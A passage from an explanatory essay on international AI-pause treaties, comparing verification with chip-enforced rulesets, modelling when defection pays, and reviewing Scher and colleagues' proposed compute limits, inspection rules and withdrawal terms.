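Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on chips that enforce a ruleset. The argument for enforcement by chips is that a government couldn't simply ignore the rules. It would have to manufacture unrestricted chips, which would give others time to react. But a state that had secretly learned to disable the restrictions could race ahead while its rival's chips went on obeying them. It might also refuse to sign the update that would lift the restrictions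 on its rival's chips. Under a verification-based agreement, if one state breaks the rules, its rival can immediately use its own chips without restriction.

Verification has a serious drawback too. Both sides keep large numbers of chips that they could switch to forbidden work at any moment, so if the agreement collapsed, a very fast race might follow. Aarne and Petrie would favour a ruleset if even a brief violation could be catastrophic or decisive.

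Their simple model shows how much either design can achieve. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The agreement is stable if

(value of winning) × (chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (first defector's chance of winning) < 1.

| Value of winning | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | First defector's chance of winning must be below |
|---|---|---|
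| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the first row reasonable, and think hardware that detected violations quickly could probably keep a defector's chance of winning below 74%. Quick detection would not be enough in the last row, where defection is worthwhile above a 37% chance of winning, because an equally matched defector would win about half the time even if the other side responded at once. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a 50% chance is enough to make defection worthwhile whenever winning is worth more than about 2.2. They say the value would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to how much they had, and chose 1.5 as a compromise between that and near-indifference to further gains.

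Better detection can therefore save an agreement between governments that see the prize as moderate. Governments that see it as very large would prefer an even race to the agreement, so the treaty also needs a penalty or a better deal for the state tempted to leave. Making the pause itself more valuable can improve the deal. Gan finds that if both countries verifiably do the same safety research, the agreement in the main example can last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

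### Limits far below the danger

Scher and colleagues try to lengthen breakout time by setting strict limits long before AI becomes dangerous. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

- No state may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- No state may use more than 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model.
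- Training runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

A developer with 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But limits on chips weaken as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after two years the same 16 chips could do the work of 144. Their proposal would therefore also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered groups of chips, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

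Under the draft, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal demand. But the demand has to come from an executive council that decides by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Baruch had wanted to abolish this kind of veto. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting each country gather its own intelligence and take protective action alone. In practice, the penalty for an American or Chinese violation would depend mostly on what the other country was prepared to do.

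A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips. A government leaving to race would be very unlikely to do this voluntarily. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, or chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. These measures could cut the response time from years to minutes. They would also let either country threaten the other's AI industry in an ordinary trade dispute, which is probably why neither would accept them easily.

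### Why a limit at the trigger may come too late

The height of the limit matters because it determines how long a hidden group of chips would need to exceed it. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a group as small as 1,000 H100s. At the speed they assume, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days but would need more than three years for 10²⁶. If a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, inspectors have plenty of time. If automated researchers make training ten times as efficient, the same system takes 10²⁵ FLOP and inspectors have about four months.

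An agreement that takes effect only at the research-automation trigger starts at the wrong end of this range, because its members already have AI systems that can do most AI research. A ban on further training doesn't remove those systems. A violator could use them to search for better algorithms, then train a more capable model in a short final run. Scher and colleagues want limits before anyone trains such systems, because governments would otherwise also have to control how people use finished models. That would require more intrusive inspections, since checking what an existing model is working on is much harder than checking whether chips are training a new one.

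Scher and colleagues' own draft is open to a milder form of this objection, because it lets states keep their chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reply that dismantling them would give up the benefits of today's AI, and that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules should be enough.

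Those who prefer to wait for the trigger can make much the same reply to those who favor earlier limits, since such limits require countries to give up more and are harder to win support for. Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest building up to one in stages, starting with sharing information and researching verification.

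Even if the halt itself begins late, some of the preparation has to happen before the trigger. The draft gives states 120 days to find their large groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and register them. If governments started this work only at the trigger, a violator that needed six months to break out would be four months along before inspectors had a complete list of places to visit.
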